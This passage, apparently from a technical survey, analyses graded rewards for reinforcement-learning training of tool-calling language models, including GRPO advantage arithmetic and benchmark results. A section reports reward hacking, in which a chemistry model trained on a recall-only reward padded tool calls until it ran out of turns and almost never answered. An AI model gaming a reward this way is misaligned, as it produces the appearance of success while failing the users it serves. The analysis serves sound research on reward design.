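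The next table applies the three graded rewards to the restaurant example, leaving out format rewards. It assumes that every function listed is available and takes the same arguments. `reserve_table` does the same job as `book_table`.

| Output | ToolRL | Sim-RL | *MATCH* |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cancel_table`, all arguments as in the reference | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| `reserve_table`, all arguments as in the reference | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
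| `book_table`, all three values wrong | 0.40 | 0 | 0.70 |
| `book_table`, `time="19:00"` | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| `book_table`, `time="8 pm"` | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Gating reverses the order of the two earlier calls. The cancellation falls from 0.80 to 0, and the booking with three wrong values rises from 0.40 to 0.70. Sim-RL also gives the cancellation 0, because it compares only calls with the same name. But it gives no credit for the name itself, so the booking also scores 0 if its wrong values share no words with the right ones.

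The second row shows a drawback of gating. `reserve_table` would have done what the user wanted, but the gated rewards give it zero. ToolRL's formula gives it 0.80, but only by accident, since it gives the cancellation the same score. None of the three rewards can distinguish a harmful substitute from a useful one, because the difference lies in what the functions do.

*MATCH* also loses some of the detail that graded rewards are meant to provide. Its score for values is all or nothing, so a call gets 0.70 whether it has one wrong value or three. If all four rollouts for a prompt call the right function with the right argument names but each get at least one value wrong, they all score 0.70 and the group produces no gradient. ToolRL's formula would give 0.80, 0.60 or 0.40, depending on the number of mistakes. This matters because values are the hardest part for models to get right, as the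 ToolSample experiments showed.

The sets of argument names must be identical, so the working WordPress call without the optional `user_agent` scores 0.40, lower than under ToolRL or Sim-RL, while the call that checks the wrong website scores 0.70. *MATCH* normalises arguments before comparing them, but its description doesn't mention filling in defaults. Extra calls aren't penalised, so a model that books the table at 19:00, 20:00 and 21:00 gets full marks.

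### Does the gated reward train better models?

*MATCH* tested its gated reward by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ToolRL's 4,000 examples with four rollouts per prompt, then replaced that reward with ToolRL's or a binary one. It measured accuracy on two benchmarks. API-Bank consists of dialogues that require calls to 73 tools, at three levels of difficulty. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, version 3 (BFCL V3), covers single-turn calls, multi-turn tasks, and requests that no available function fits.

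Some runs used *MATCH*'s curriculum, which selects prompts by difficulty, and others trained on every prompt in every epoch.

| Reward | API-Bank, curriculum | API-Bank, all prompts | BFCL V3, curriculum | BFCL V3, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | 72.19% | 66.67% | 62.87% | 59.62% |
| ToolRL | 65.33% | 64.32% | 60.05% | 57.73% |
| Binary | 64.82% | 60.47% | 57.38% | 53.91% |

The gated reward has the highest accuracy in every column. Before training, the model scored 62.48% on API-Bank and 41.97% on BFCL V3. Training with the binary reward and no curriculum slightly lowered its API-Bank score.

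The comparison under the curriculum may not isolate the effect of the reward, because changing the reward probably also changes which prompts are used for training. The curriculum estimates a prompt's difficulty from a running average of the rewards its rollouts earned. In each epoch it selects the prompts within 0.3 of the average difficulty, plus the hardest 30% of the more difficult prompts outside that band. Only the runs on all prompts hold the training data fixed. In those runs, the gated reward leads ToolRL's by 2.35 points on API-Bank, compared with 6.86 under the curriculum. The published percentages fit a test of 597 questions, which makes those leads 14 and 41 questions.

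The experiments also don't isolate the effect of gating, because the two rewards differ in other ways: how they weight long calls, whether they give credit for some correct values, and how they treat surplus calls and format errors. The experiments lack an obvious comparison, a run with *MATCH*'s weights and no gate. If the version of ToolRL's reward in these experiments already paired calls by function name, none of the difference in results would come from closing the leak.

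The BFCL V3 results give some reason to doubt that credit for wrong functions explains much of the gated reward's 2.82-point lead over ToolRL's reward under the curriculum. About three quarters of that lead comes from multi-turn tasks, where accuracy was 22.63% against 16.25%. The lead is about one point in each of the two main single-turn categories. If such credit had taught the ToolRL-trained model to choose badly, single-turn tests should show it too, since many require a choice among several functions. *MATCH* doesn't report how often each model chose the wrong function, which would be the most direct evidence.

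Another set of runs kept the curriculum and removed parts of the gated reward. With credit for function names alone, the model reached 64.15% on API-Bank. Adding credit for argument names raised this to 69.51%, and adding credit for values raised it to 72.19%. The 64.15% is surprising because any call to the right function earned the maximum reward, however wrong its arguments, yet the model finished only 1.18 points behind the one trained on ToolRL's full reward. Either the untrained model already filled in arguments fairly well, or ToolRL's extra detail contributed little in this setting.

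Giving credit for values raised accuracy only at Level 3, the hardest level of API-Bank, from 45.80% to 62.60%. Accuracy fell by more than a percentage point at the two easier levels. Much of the method's success in the other comparisons also came from Level 3. With the same curriculum, ToolRL's reward reached 47.33% there and the binary reward reached 41.98%. The gated reward reached 43.51% without the extra hard prompts.

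The curriculum's starting estimates mattered almost as much as the reward. *MATCH* normally sets each prompt's initial difficulty by sampling 128 answers from the untrained model. Accuracy on API-Bank fell from 72.19% to 68.17% when every prompt started with the same difficulty, and to 65.83% when the starting difficulties were random. Level 3 accuracy dropped to 45.80% and 42.75%, respectively.

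The complete method scored 62.60% at Level 3, while every variant with a published Level 3 score stayed below 48%. Perhaps the method needs all its parts together. But *MATCH* describes no repeated runs, and if the main run did unusually well on the 131 Level 3 questions by chance, every ablated part would look important. Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because two other settings of the reward's weights reached 71.50% and 72.50% overall, which would be hard without a high Level 3 score.

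The tests of those weights also give a rough idea of the noise. Weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 gave 69.49%, 2.70 points below the default of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Such a small change in the weights seems unlikely to matter that much, and the difference is larger than the gated reward's 2.35-point lead over ToolRL's reward on all prompts. However, all seven settings beat the 65.33% that ToolRL's reward gave under the curriculum, the lowest by about four points. The advantage of the whole package under the curriculum is therefore fairly credible for this model, though the advantage of the reward alone is much less certain.

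On other models, the full *MATCH* method beat the API-Bank scores that Qian and colleagues published for ToolRL by 6.53 points with Llama-3.2-3B, but by only 1.17 with Qwen2.5-3B and 0.67 with Qwen2.5-1.5B. These comparisons include the effect of the curriculum, and the training settings also differ. Qian and colleagues sampled rollouts at a higher temperature, which makes them more varied, and did not penalize drift from the original model.

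## What does group-relative training do with small differences in reward?

GRPO preserves the order of the rewards in a group and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but discards the absolute sizes of those gaps. A scoring error that is small on a 0-to-1 scale can therefore produce as strong an update as the difference between a right call and a wrong one. The groups of four rewards below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

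| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.0433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

In the first group, one call is correct and three are worthless. In the second, all four are wrong, but one is slightly closer to the reference. The reward gaps in the second group are a tenth as large, but so is the standard deviation, so dividing by it gives both groups the same advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two rollouts, this division keeps only the sign of the reward difference.

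Suppose four rollouts for the New York City weather call get the unit right but give the city as "Boston", "Chicago", "NYC" and "Kansas City". Sim-RL scores them 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. Training then pushes the model toward "Kansas City" as strongly as it would toward the only correct call in a group. It also pushes the model away from "NYC", which may well be a valid argument.

Binary rewards can't produce this amplification of small differences, because the standard deviation of a group with both right and wrong answers never gets very small. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, show that with eight rollouts this standard deviation varies by a factor of at most 1.51. They trained models to recommend films, books and music, using titles that people had suggested in online threads. If the reward for a title is the fraction of people who suggested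 it, a title with one vote out of 40 can get the same advantage as a title with all 40. In one run with this fractional reward, a measure of the model's drift from its starting point rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different model trained normally with the same reward once the researchers controlled the length of its lists, so they regard the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

### Near misses beside a correct call

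Training can still reinforce wrong calls when the group contains a correct one. Suppose one call is correct, two are near misses that score 0.8, and one is worthless.

| Scoring of the same four calls | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Graded | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | +0.91, +0.39, +0.39, −1.69 |
| Binary | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

The graded reward gives the two near misses together almost as much positive advantage as the correct call. The binary reward gives each near miss the same negative advantage as the worthless call, a limitation that *Learning from Failures* (2026) also points out.

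The direction of the push depends on the other rollouts. If the worthless call had been a third near miss, the rewards would have been 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, and all three near misses would have had an advantage of −0.58. In general, take a group with $c$ correct calls, $z$ calls that score 0, and any number of near misses that all score $s$. The near misses are above the group mean, and so get reinforced, if

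$$s > \frac{c}{c+z}$$

With $s = 0.8$, training reinforces near misses until correct calls outnumber worthless ones by four to one, and discourages them after that. This can work like a curriculum, in which the model first learns to get close and then to get the call exactly right. But the model must sometimes produce correct calls for this to work. If it makes the same near miss in every rollout, all the advantages are 0 and the reward no longer pushes it toward the correct call.

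*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often GRPO reinforces failures. An 8-billion-parameter model was trained to judge which of two solutions to a coding or mathematics problem was correct. The reward was 1 or 0.5 for favouring the right solution, depending on the margin, and −1 or −2 for failing to. In one early training batch, 18% of the rollouts failed but still had a positive advantage. In one example, a rollout with a reward of −1 had a positive advantage because its group's mean reward was −1.125. The 18% figure comes from a single batch and a reward that doesn't measure similarity, so the rate for tool calls could be quite different.

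### Useful signal and amplified error

Amplifying small reward differences also makes partial credit work when every call in a group fails, because the best failed call gets a full-strength update even if its reward is only slightly higher than the others'. The developer wants this when that call has the right function and the others don't.

Su, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Agentic RL with Progressive Reward Shaping and Value-based Sampling Policy Optimization*, trained question-answering agents that use search tools. With a binary reward, about 60% of the tasks in each batch gave no training signal. A graded reward for parseable tool calls, correct format and answer quality greatly reduced that share.

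Whether the extra updates help depends on what the small differences measure. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as true quality plus noise, and concludes that normalisation helps when rewards are reliable but hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related result, that the noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards.

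A similarity reward always gives the same call the same score, which may make its errors worse than random noise. Random noise favours different rollouts at different times, so its effects partly cancel over many updates. ROUGE-L scores "Kansas City" above "NYC" every time, so the effects of that error accumulate.

### Dropping the division

One remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats how these methods handle the standard deviation as the essential difference between them. Without the division, the rewards 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 give advantages of −0.025 three times and +0.075, a tenth the size of those in the group with one correct call. The near misses in the other example still have positive advantages, at +0.15 each, because removing division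 by a positive number doesn't change the sign.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* found that dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation improved results with dense, noisy rewards and made little difference on mathematics with binary rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found a serious failure with ToolRL's reward when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ToolRL's data five times with each method. Without the division, the model's average accuracy on BFCL V3 was 29.26%, against 30.18% for ordinary GRPO, but the share of outputs in the correct format fell from 76.33% to 0%.

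Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability. A more specific explanation may be that correctness has six times the range of format in ToolRL's reward. If four rollouts differ only in that one has the right format, that rollout gets an advantage of +0.75 without division by the group's standard deviation. A perfect call grouped with three that have the lowest correctness score gets +4.5. With the division, both get +1.73. Much of the format signal lies in small differences in total reward, so dropping the division shrinks that signal along with the scoring errors.

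A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that a group with small differences in reward gets a small update. Li and colleagues found that training with their fractional reward kept improving under this scheme, but dividing by each group's own standard deviation gave better results on their 2-billion-parameter model.

### Normalising each reward separately

When the reward is a sum, the part that varies most dominates the advantage. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores, and with ordinary GRPO, a Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability.

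Their remedy is to compute a separate advantage for each reward and add the advantages up:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{k,i} - \operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)}$$

A judge model preferred the resulting Llama translations to the untrained model's in 68.8% of cases, compared with 35.6% for ordinary GRPO and 42.6% for Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO beat ordinary GRPO in four of the five combinations of model and language, but did worse in the fifth.

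GDPO uses the same sum and then normalises it across the batch. In Liu and colleagues' simplest example, two rollouts each receive two binary rewards. GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better rollout earns one of the rewards or both. GDPO gives advantages twice as large when it earns both. With ToolRL's rewards, averaged over five runs, the differences were modest but consistent:

| Model | Method | BFCL V3 accuracy | Correct format |
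|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

This is some of the better evidence for any of the remedies, because it uses an actual tool-call similarity reward and repeated runs. But GDPO doesn't fix small gaps within one reward, and can give them more influence. Suppose four rollouts score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 for correctness and 1, 1, 1 and 0 for format. GRPO adds the scores before normalising and gives the last rollout an advantage of −1.73. GDPO normalises each reward separately and gives it +1.73 for correctness and −1.73 for format, so scoring 0.1 higher on correctness cancels a complete format failure. Separate normalisation also removes the six-to-one weight that ToolRL gives correctness over format, unless the developer applies weights to the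 advantages afterwards.

Adjusting reward weights may not be enough when one reward is much easier to earn than another. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, models quickly learned to keep answers under a length limit, at some expense to correctness early in training. Halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. Gating the length reward, so that the model earned it only for correct answers, worked better. Under GDPO, accuracy on AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with gating, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

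*SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and applies each advantage only to the tokens it concerns. The reward for tool use updates the reasoning and calls, and the reward for the final answer updates the answer. This prevents a good answer from reinforcing a bad call earlier in the same rollout. Compared with GRPO on the same data and rewards, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate by 2.53 points on held-out tasks from the training dataset, 1.36 on single-turn BFCL and 9.15 on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service.

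The method relies on the tool reward being right, though. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks where an order is, and the model calls `get_order_history` instead of the reference's `get_order_status`. The tool reward is negative, but the history includes the delivery status and the model answers correctly. The answer's reward is the only evidence that the call worked, and the method keeps that reward from reaching the call.

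### Filtering and resampling groups

Ni and colleagues discard groups whose mean reward is exactly 0 or 1. When scores are graded, this filter seldom removes failing groups, because one shared word in one argument raises the mean above 0. It also keeps groups of identical calls that each score 0.5 and groups whose rewards differ by tiny, misleading amounts.

The rule could discard a useful group. Format errors score −1, so a group of four perfect calls and four calls with format errors has a mean of 0. But Ni and colleagues justify the rule by the range of the answer score alone, 0 to 1, so their program may apply it only to that score.

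Su and colleagues test the variance instead, which catches identical scores at any level. They drop groups with a variance below 0.000001 and fill the gaps with repeats of other groups from the batch. Their method, called VSPO, favours groups with a high value

$$V = (R_{\max} - \mu)\,\sigma^2$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest reward in the batch, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the group's mean and variance. Unlike the advantage, this value depends on the absolute size of the gaps. If $R_{\max}$ is 1, the group with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1 has a value of 0.141, and the group with 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 has a value of 0.0009. At the setting Su and colleagues used, VSPO would repeat the first about four times as often as the second. But the second group stays in the batch, with its full-size advantages.

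On long-form questions, VSPO raised the share of answers that matched the reference from 73.0% to 76.9%, but the share free of hallucinations fell from 90.8% to 87.5%. The gain in matches depended on a cap that keeps a repeated group from counting more than twice as much as a single one. Without the cap, the match rate was 72.0%, slightly below ordinary GRPO.

### Adding noise to discrete rewards

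*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) creates small differences on purpose by adding zero-mean random noise, typically between −0.05 and 0.05, to each discrete reward. Groups with identical rewards then still produce an update. Accuracy rose from 89.07% to 90.76% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 48.01% to 52.55% on the harder MATH set. Models trained with noise for 1,000 steps did better than models trained without it for 9,000.

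In a group of four failures, noise of 0.01, −0.02, 0.03 and −0.02 gives advantages of about +0.47, −0.94, +1.41 and −0.94. These are as large as advantages from real differences in reward, but their directions are random, so their effects tend to cancel over time. The noise contains no information about which failure is best, so it can't replace partial credit. It also adds little to a reward that is already graded. When Wei and colleagues added noise to continuous scores from a learned reward model, they saw no discernible effect on speed or accuracy.

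### Raising the baseline

None of these changes reliably stops training from reinforcing near misses. Garg and colleagues address this directly by replacing the group mean with a fixed threshold whenever the mean is below that threshold. With their threshold of 0, a failed rollout can't get a positive advantage. The accuracy of the model trained on coding problems fell from 67.1% to 65.5% on coding but rose from 60.2% to 61.7% on mathematics. The model trained on mathematics lost 1.5 points on mathematics and gained only 0.2 on coding.

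The threshold suits their reward because every success scores at least 0.5 and every failure scores −1 or less. A similarity reward has no such gap. A developer might set the threshold at 0.9 to exclude near misses that score 0.8, but rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0 would then give advantages of +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.9 before any scaling. Training would reinforce the correct call only very weakly, and would never reinforce a valid call that scored 0.5 because of its wording.

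## How have models gamed tool-call matching, and what stopped them?

In the clearest documented case, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer chemistry questions with tools, for example by looking up a compound's database number and using it to find the molecular weight. When the reward measured only recall (the share of reference calls that the model made), the model learned to call tools until it ran out of turns and almost never gave an answer.

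### The chemistry experiment

Each question has a reference chain of two to six calls, 3.15 on average. The model makes one call per turn, receives the tool's actual result, and has up to 16 turns to reach an answer. Dariani and colleagues trained on 1,566 questions for 100 steps, with five rollouts per question, and tested on 200 others. They left out the supervised training on worked examples that begins their full method, so that the reward was the only training signal.

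The recall reward counts a reference call as found if the rollout contains a call to the same tool with the same arguments. It doesn't penalize extra calls or depend on the final answer. A second version uses F1 instead of recall, so precision also affects the reward. The tool scores below compare only tool names.

| | Before training | Recall reward | F1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool precision | 85.09 | 19.70 | 94.33 |
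| Tool recall | 86.17 | 98.25 | 89.98 |
| Tool F1 | 85.62 | 32.82 | 92.11 |
| Calls per question | – | 18.33 | 3.06 |
| Calls to a tool already used | – | 49.6% | 1.1% |
| Episodes that ended without an answer | – | 97.0% | 0.0% |

Dariani and colleagues credit the precision term with raising tool F1 from 32.82 to 95.38, but the 95.38 comes from a different F1 reward. The comparable figure is 92.11. Most of that rise only recovers what training on the recall reward had lost, since the untrained model already scored 85.62. The untrained model also answered 54% of the questions correctly, whereas the recall-trained model left 97% unanswered and so answered at most 3% correctly.

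The extra calls did improve recall of argument values, which was 85.96 with the recall reward and 82.72 with the F1 reward. The table counts any further call to a tool already used as a repeat, so many of the repeats may have been new guesses at the arguments. If the reference call looks up the weight of compound 258 and the model is unsure of the compound's number, trying several numbers can raise its recall but not lower it.

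The limit of 16 turns didn't prevent any of this. A limit without a cost for each call only determines where the padding stops. (The average of 18.33 calls is above 16, which the paper doesn't explain. Perhaps some turns contained several calls.)

### Why precision closes the gap

Suppose the reference has $g$ calls and the model has made $n$ calls, of which $m$ match. The model considers one more call, which has probability $q$ of matching a reference call it hasn't yet found. Expected recall rises by $q/g$, so another guess never hurts. F1 is $2m/(n+g)$, and its expected value rises only if

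$$q > \frac{m}{n+g} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

If the model has made two calls, both correct, and the reference contains three, F1 is 0.8, and a third call raises the expected score only if it has more than a 40% chance of being right. Under IoU, the threshold is 33%. Once the model has found every reference call, any further call lowers both scores. But if nothing matches yet, F1 is 0 and another guess can't lower it, so the model still has some incentive to guess on questions it can't solve.

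Dariani and colleagues tested two other F1 rewards. One compared only the sets of tool names, so repeating a tool didn't lower the reward. Still, only 0.6% of the model's calls were repeats, probably because repeats couldn't raise this reward either, whereas a repeat with new arguments could raise the recall reward.

ToolRL's and *MATCH*'s rewards could be gamed in a similar way, because they don't penalize a second call to the same function, which may match an argument that the first call got wrong. Models trained with ToolRL's reward show little sign of exploiting this. Qian and colleagues counted web searches on Bamboogle, a set of questions that each require several facts. Training from the original model raised the 7B model's average from 1.42 searches to 1.63 and lowered the 3B model's from 1.77 to 1.32. This is only indirect evidence, because the exploit involves several calls within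 one step, while the Bamboogle counts cover a whole conversation.

The other F1 reward in the chemistry experiment based half its score on whether the answer contained every value that the reference calls returned. The values had to match exactly, so an answer that rounded 217.06 to 217.1 lost credit. Only 57% of the numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1% of the correct value. Training was less stable with this reward than with the other two F1 versions.

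Stopping the padding also doesn't guarantee better answers. When Dariani and colleagues applied the main F1 reward to a Llama model after supervised training, tool F1 rose from 94.75 to 95.93, but the share of correct answers fell from 69.5% to 64.0%, a loss of 11 questions out of 200. The same step raised the share of correct answers for Qwen-2.5-7B from 65.5% to 68.5%. The reward gave no credit for the answer, so it didn't directly penalize wrong ones.

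In one comparison, Zhan and colleagues saw a milder case of padding when they trained Qwen3-8B with their version of ToolPO, an earlier method that adds the share of reference calls the model got right (recall) to a judge model's verdict on the whole rollout. The average number of calls rose from 1.71 to 3.98, about twice the number in the references, and strict success fell to about 32%. Rewarding recall probably contributed, but it can't explain why a 7B model trained the same way stopped closing its tool-call tags and so made fewer valid calls over time.

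### Call budgets and deductions

F1 charges for the first unnecessary call, which can be too strict. A model may need to search or list files before it can act, and the reference may reach the same result without those steps. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, keep recall as a main part of the reward and add a separate penalty with some slack. They trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 20 simulated services, such as a bank and a calendar, whose state changes when the model calls a tool. For a reference with $g$ calls, the budget and the penalty are

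$$B = g + \lceil 0.5\,g \rceil \qquad R_{\text{efficiency}} = -0.5 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\, n - B)}{B}$$

A task with four reference calls therefore has a budget of six. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* uses a simpler penalty, a fixed deduction of 0.1 per surplus call. The table compares these penalties for outputs that contain all three reference calls plus some useless ones. The budget column shows the penalty after multiplying by 0.15, the weight Abdelaziz and colleagues give it in a total reward of at most 1.3.

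| Calls made | Recall | F1 | Budget penalty | Fixed deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.86 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.015 | −0.3 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.29 | −0.195 | −1.5 |

The budget penalty is light. Finding one more of the three reference calls adds 0.167 to the reward through recall, so on these two terms alone the model could make 16 calls to find it and still increase its reward. Other parts of the reward also discourage extra calls, including a form of precision that measures the share of the model's calls whose function appears in the reference. GRPO can also amplify the penalty. If all rollouts in a group find every reference call and differ only in their number of extra calls, the penalty can determine which ones training reinforces.

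Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B with parts of the reward changed. The flat budget has no slack, so $B = g$. T-Eval, the only new benchmark here, tests separate skills such as planning.

| Reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-Bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No call penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Flat budget | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| No credit for tool names | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |

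On the first two benchmarks, a penalty with no slack did worse than no penalty. This fits the argument that models need room to explore, but the evidence is weaker than the 6.6-point gap on BFCL suggests. In another experiment, Abdelaziz and colleagues changed the model that wrote the training conversations, and Qwen3-4B's BFCL score fell by 6.4 points, yet they described those results as within noise. The flat budget also had the highest T-Eval score. The comparison omits call counts, so it doesn't directly show how much padding each version prevented, although the penalty did shrink toward zero during training with the full reward.

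The slack can also let harmful calls go unpenalized. If the reference is a single payment, the budget is two calls, so a model that pays the bill twice can get full reward, whereas F1 would give it 0.67. The budget treats an unnecessary payment the same as an unnecessary search, though only the payment does harm.

The fixed deduction for an extra call is harsher on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose the reference has one call and the model has called the wrong function, which earns 0.2 for a readable format. A second call to the right function with the right arguments raises the reward to 0.9, so the guess is worth making if its chance of success is above 12.5%. If the reference instead has five calls, and the model has made four correctly and one to a wrong function, its reward is 0.94. Adding the missing call lowers the reward to 0.90, because the missing function name is worth only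 0.06 and the deduction for a sixth call is 0.1. The rule would have stopped the chemistry model's padding, but here it discourages the model from correcting itself. The study didn't test the deduction separately.

### Requiring the right number of calls

Zhan and colleagues use a "hard cardinality check", which requires the first step that contains calls to have exactly as many as the reference's first step. It doesn't limit the total number of calls. The check makes up 30% of the score for tool use, and is meant to prevent redundant calls and to make the model issue independent calls together.

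One of their own examples shows the drawback. A user wants to compare the stock prices of Apple and Microsoft, and the reference requests both at once. The model first makes an unnecessary company search, then looks up the two prices one at a time and compares them correctly. It scores 0.65 for tool use, losing only 0.05 for the search and 0.30 to the count check. Without the search, two correct lookups made one at a time would still score only 0.70. That may be reasonable if speed matters, but it penalises a valid approach much more than it penalises the redundant search.

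The check also ignores what the calls are and how many follow in later steps, so other parts of the score have to catch those errors. Giving all five parts of the score equal weight reduced the check's share to 20%, and accuracy fell from 69.77% to 69.18% on BFCL and from 41.02% to 38.62% on τ²-Bench. The other weights changed too, so the drops can't be attributed to the check alone.

### Does partial credit teach models to call a tool when none fits?

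Partial credit may make models worse at recognising when they should make no tool call. Suppose a model can't tell whether any tool fits a request. Making no call earns 1 if no tool fits and 0 otherwise, while making a call earns 0 if no tool fits. If a tool does fit, the model's call is exactly right 40% of the time, and a graded reward gives it 0.8 on average. With a binary reward, calling has the higher expected reward when the probability that no tool fits is below 0.29. The graded reward raises that threshold to 0.44, so the model would probably call more often when unsure. (GRPO's normalisation would change the exact numbers.) If the training data contain no requests where no tool fits, neither reward gives the model any credit for making no call.

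Qian and colleagues' results allow a rough test. BFCL's irrelevance-detection score is the share of requests with no suitable function for which the model makes no call. The coarsest reward they compared gives credit for correctness only if the whole set of calls matches the reference.

| Model | Before training | ToolRL's graded reward | Coarsest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82.49% | 56.44% | 12.24% |
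| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.01% | 84.85% | 77.80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.66% | 76.68% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.07% | 62.23% | 61.92% |

All three models tested with both rewards scored at least slightly better with the graded one. The difference is very large for the 1.5B model and negligible for Llama. This suggests that partial credit isn't the main cause of unnecessary calls, because if it were, removing it should have raised these scores.

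The 1.5B model's fall from 82.49% is weak support for the argument because the starting score is misleading. Before training with the graded reward, the model got only 16% of BFCL's basic function calls right, compared with 78% afterwards. A model that rarely produces a usable call will pass many tests of whether it refrains from calling a tool.

The 56.44% score is also sensitive to other changes in training. Qian and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the original 1.5B model in ten ways, and only two of the resulting models scored above 26% on irrelevance detection. Five of the eight low scorers had the same partial credit as the 56.44% run. One of these five differed from that run only in the range of the correctness reward, −1 to 1 instead of −3 to 3, and scored 16.44%. Another had an added reward for longer reasoning and scored 4.52%. Something other than partial credit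 must explain most of this variation.

The 7B model's score depended heavily on its starting point. With the same graded reward, it scored 76.68% when reinforcement learning began from the original model but only 14.19% when Qian and colleagues first gave it supervised training on 400 examples. The supervised training seems to have caused the low score, because the score was already down to 8.11% before reinforcement learning raised it slightly.

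The 8.11% is uncertain because the published BFCL results for the 3B and 7B models after this supervised training are identical in almost every column, so one row may be a copying error. The Bamboogle results suggest that the low score belongs to the 7B model. Its average number of searches rose from 1.42 to 3.71 after the supervised training, while the 3B model's fell from 1.77 to 0.86. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model's average was still 3.70.

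Qian and colleagues also started from models that had supervised training on 4,000 examples. Excluding the doubtful 3B result, reinforcement learning with the graded reward raised irrelevance detection in three of the seven combinations of model and supervised start and lowered it in four, never by much more than six points. Partial credit may have had some effect, but these figures don't support blaming it alone.

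### Rewards for making no call

ToolRL's printed formula doesn't define a score for correctly making no call, because the IoU of two empty sets of function names is zero divided by zero. The program therefore needs a separate rule for this case. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* states such a rule, giving a reward of 1 for no call and 0 for any call when no tool is appropriate. Abdelaziz and colleagues use the same rule for 1,122 of their 13,517 training examples.

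Neither paper trained a model without this reward for comparison, so its effect is uncertain. Abdelaziz and colleagues' Qwen3-4B model improved by 15 points on BFCL's multi-turn tasks with a missing function, and their other three models improved by 0.5 to 6.5 points. But the training data also included 1,500 conversations built around missing functions, from which the models could have learned to ask for clarification.

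An all-or-nothing reward for abstaining brings back the problem of groups without a learning signal. If a model calls a tool in 95% of rollouts where it should abstain, every rollout will make a call in 66% of groups of eight, and in 44% of the groups of 16 that Abdelaziz and colleagues use. A model that has learned to call tools almost every time may therefore be slow to unlearn it.

Rewarding abstention too much could instead make a model skip calls it should make. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on xLAM, where every request requires a call, fell from 76.6% to 41.4% after GRPO on the ToolACE training set, where 56% of examples require no call. Excessive abstention could explain the drop, but the study doesn't report how often the model declined to call. An 8B model trained the same way improved slightly on xLAM, and so did the 4B model when trained on Glaive,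 where 73% of examples require no call.

To discourage missing calls, Zhan and colleagues replace the final-answer reward with −0.5 when the reference requires a tool and the rollout contains no call. In one training run, the share of rollouts without a call fell from 10–15% to nearly zero after 50 updates. When they removed only the training signal from the final answer, 0.5% of rollouts had no call at the end of training, and removing the penalty as well raised this to 14.2%. Their main BFCL results leave out relevance detection, so they don't show whether the penalty also made the model call tools unnecessarily.

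Rewarding the absence of a call also leaves the reply unchecked, so a helpful explanation that no tool fits and an empty message both receive a reward of 1. A developer could instead compare the reply with a reference refusal, as Sim-RL's ROUGE-L score for plain-text answers would do, but a good refusal in different words might then receive very little reward.

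## What happens when ROUGE or BLEU on free text is the reward?

When a request needs no tool call, Ni and colleagues score the model's written answer by its ROUGE-L F1 against a stored reply. If the format is correct, this score alone determines the answer's reward.

Suppose a user asks for the number of runways at San Francisco airport (SFO) and for its ICAO code, the four-letter code that air traffic controllers use. The stored 12-word reply is "The ICAO code for SFO is KSFO, and it has 4 runways".

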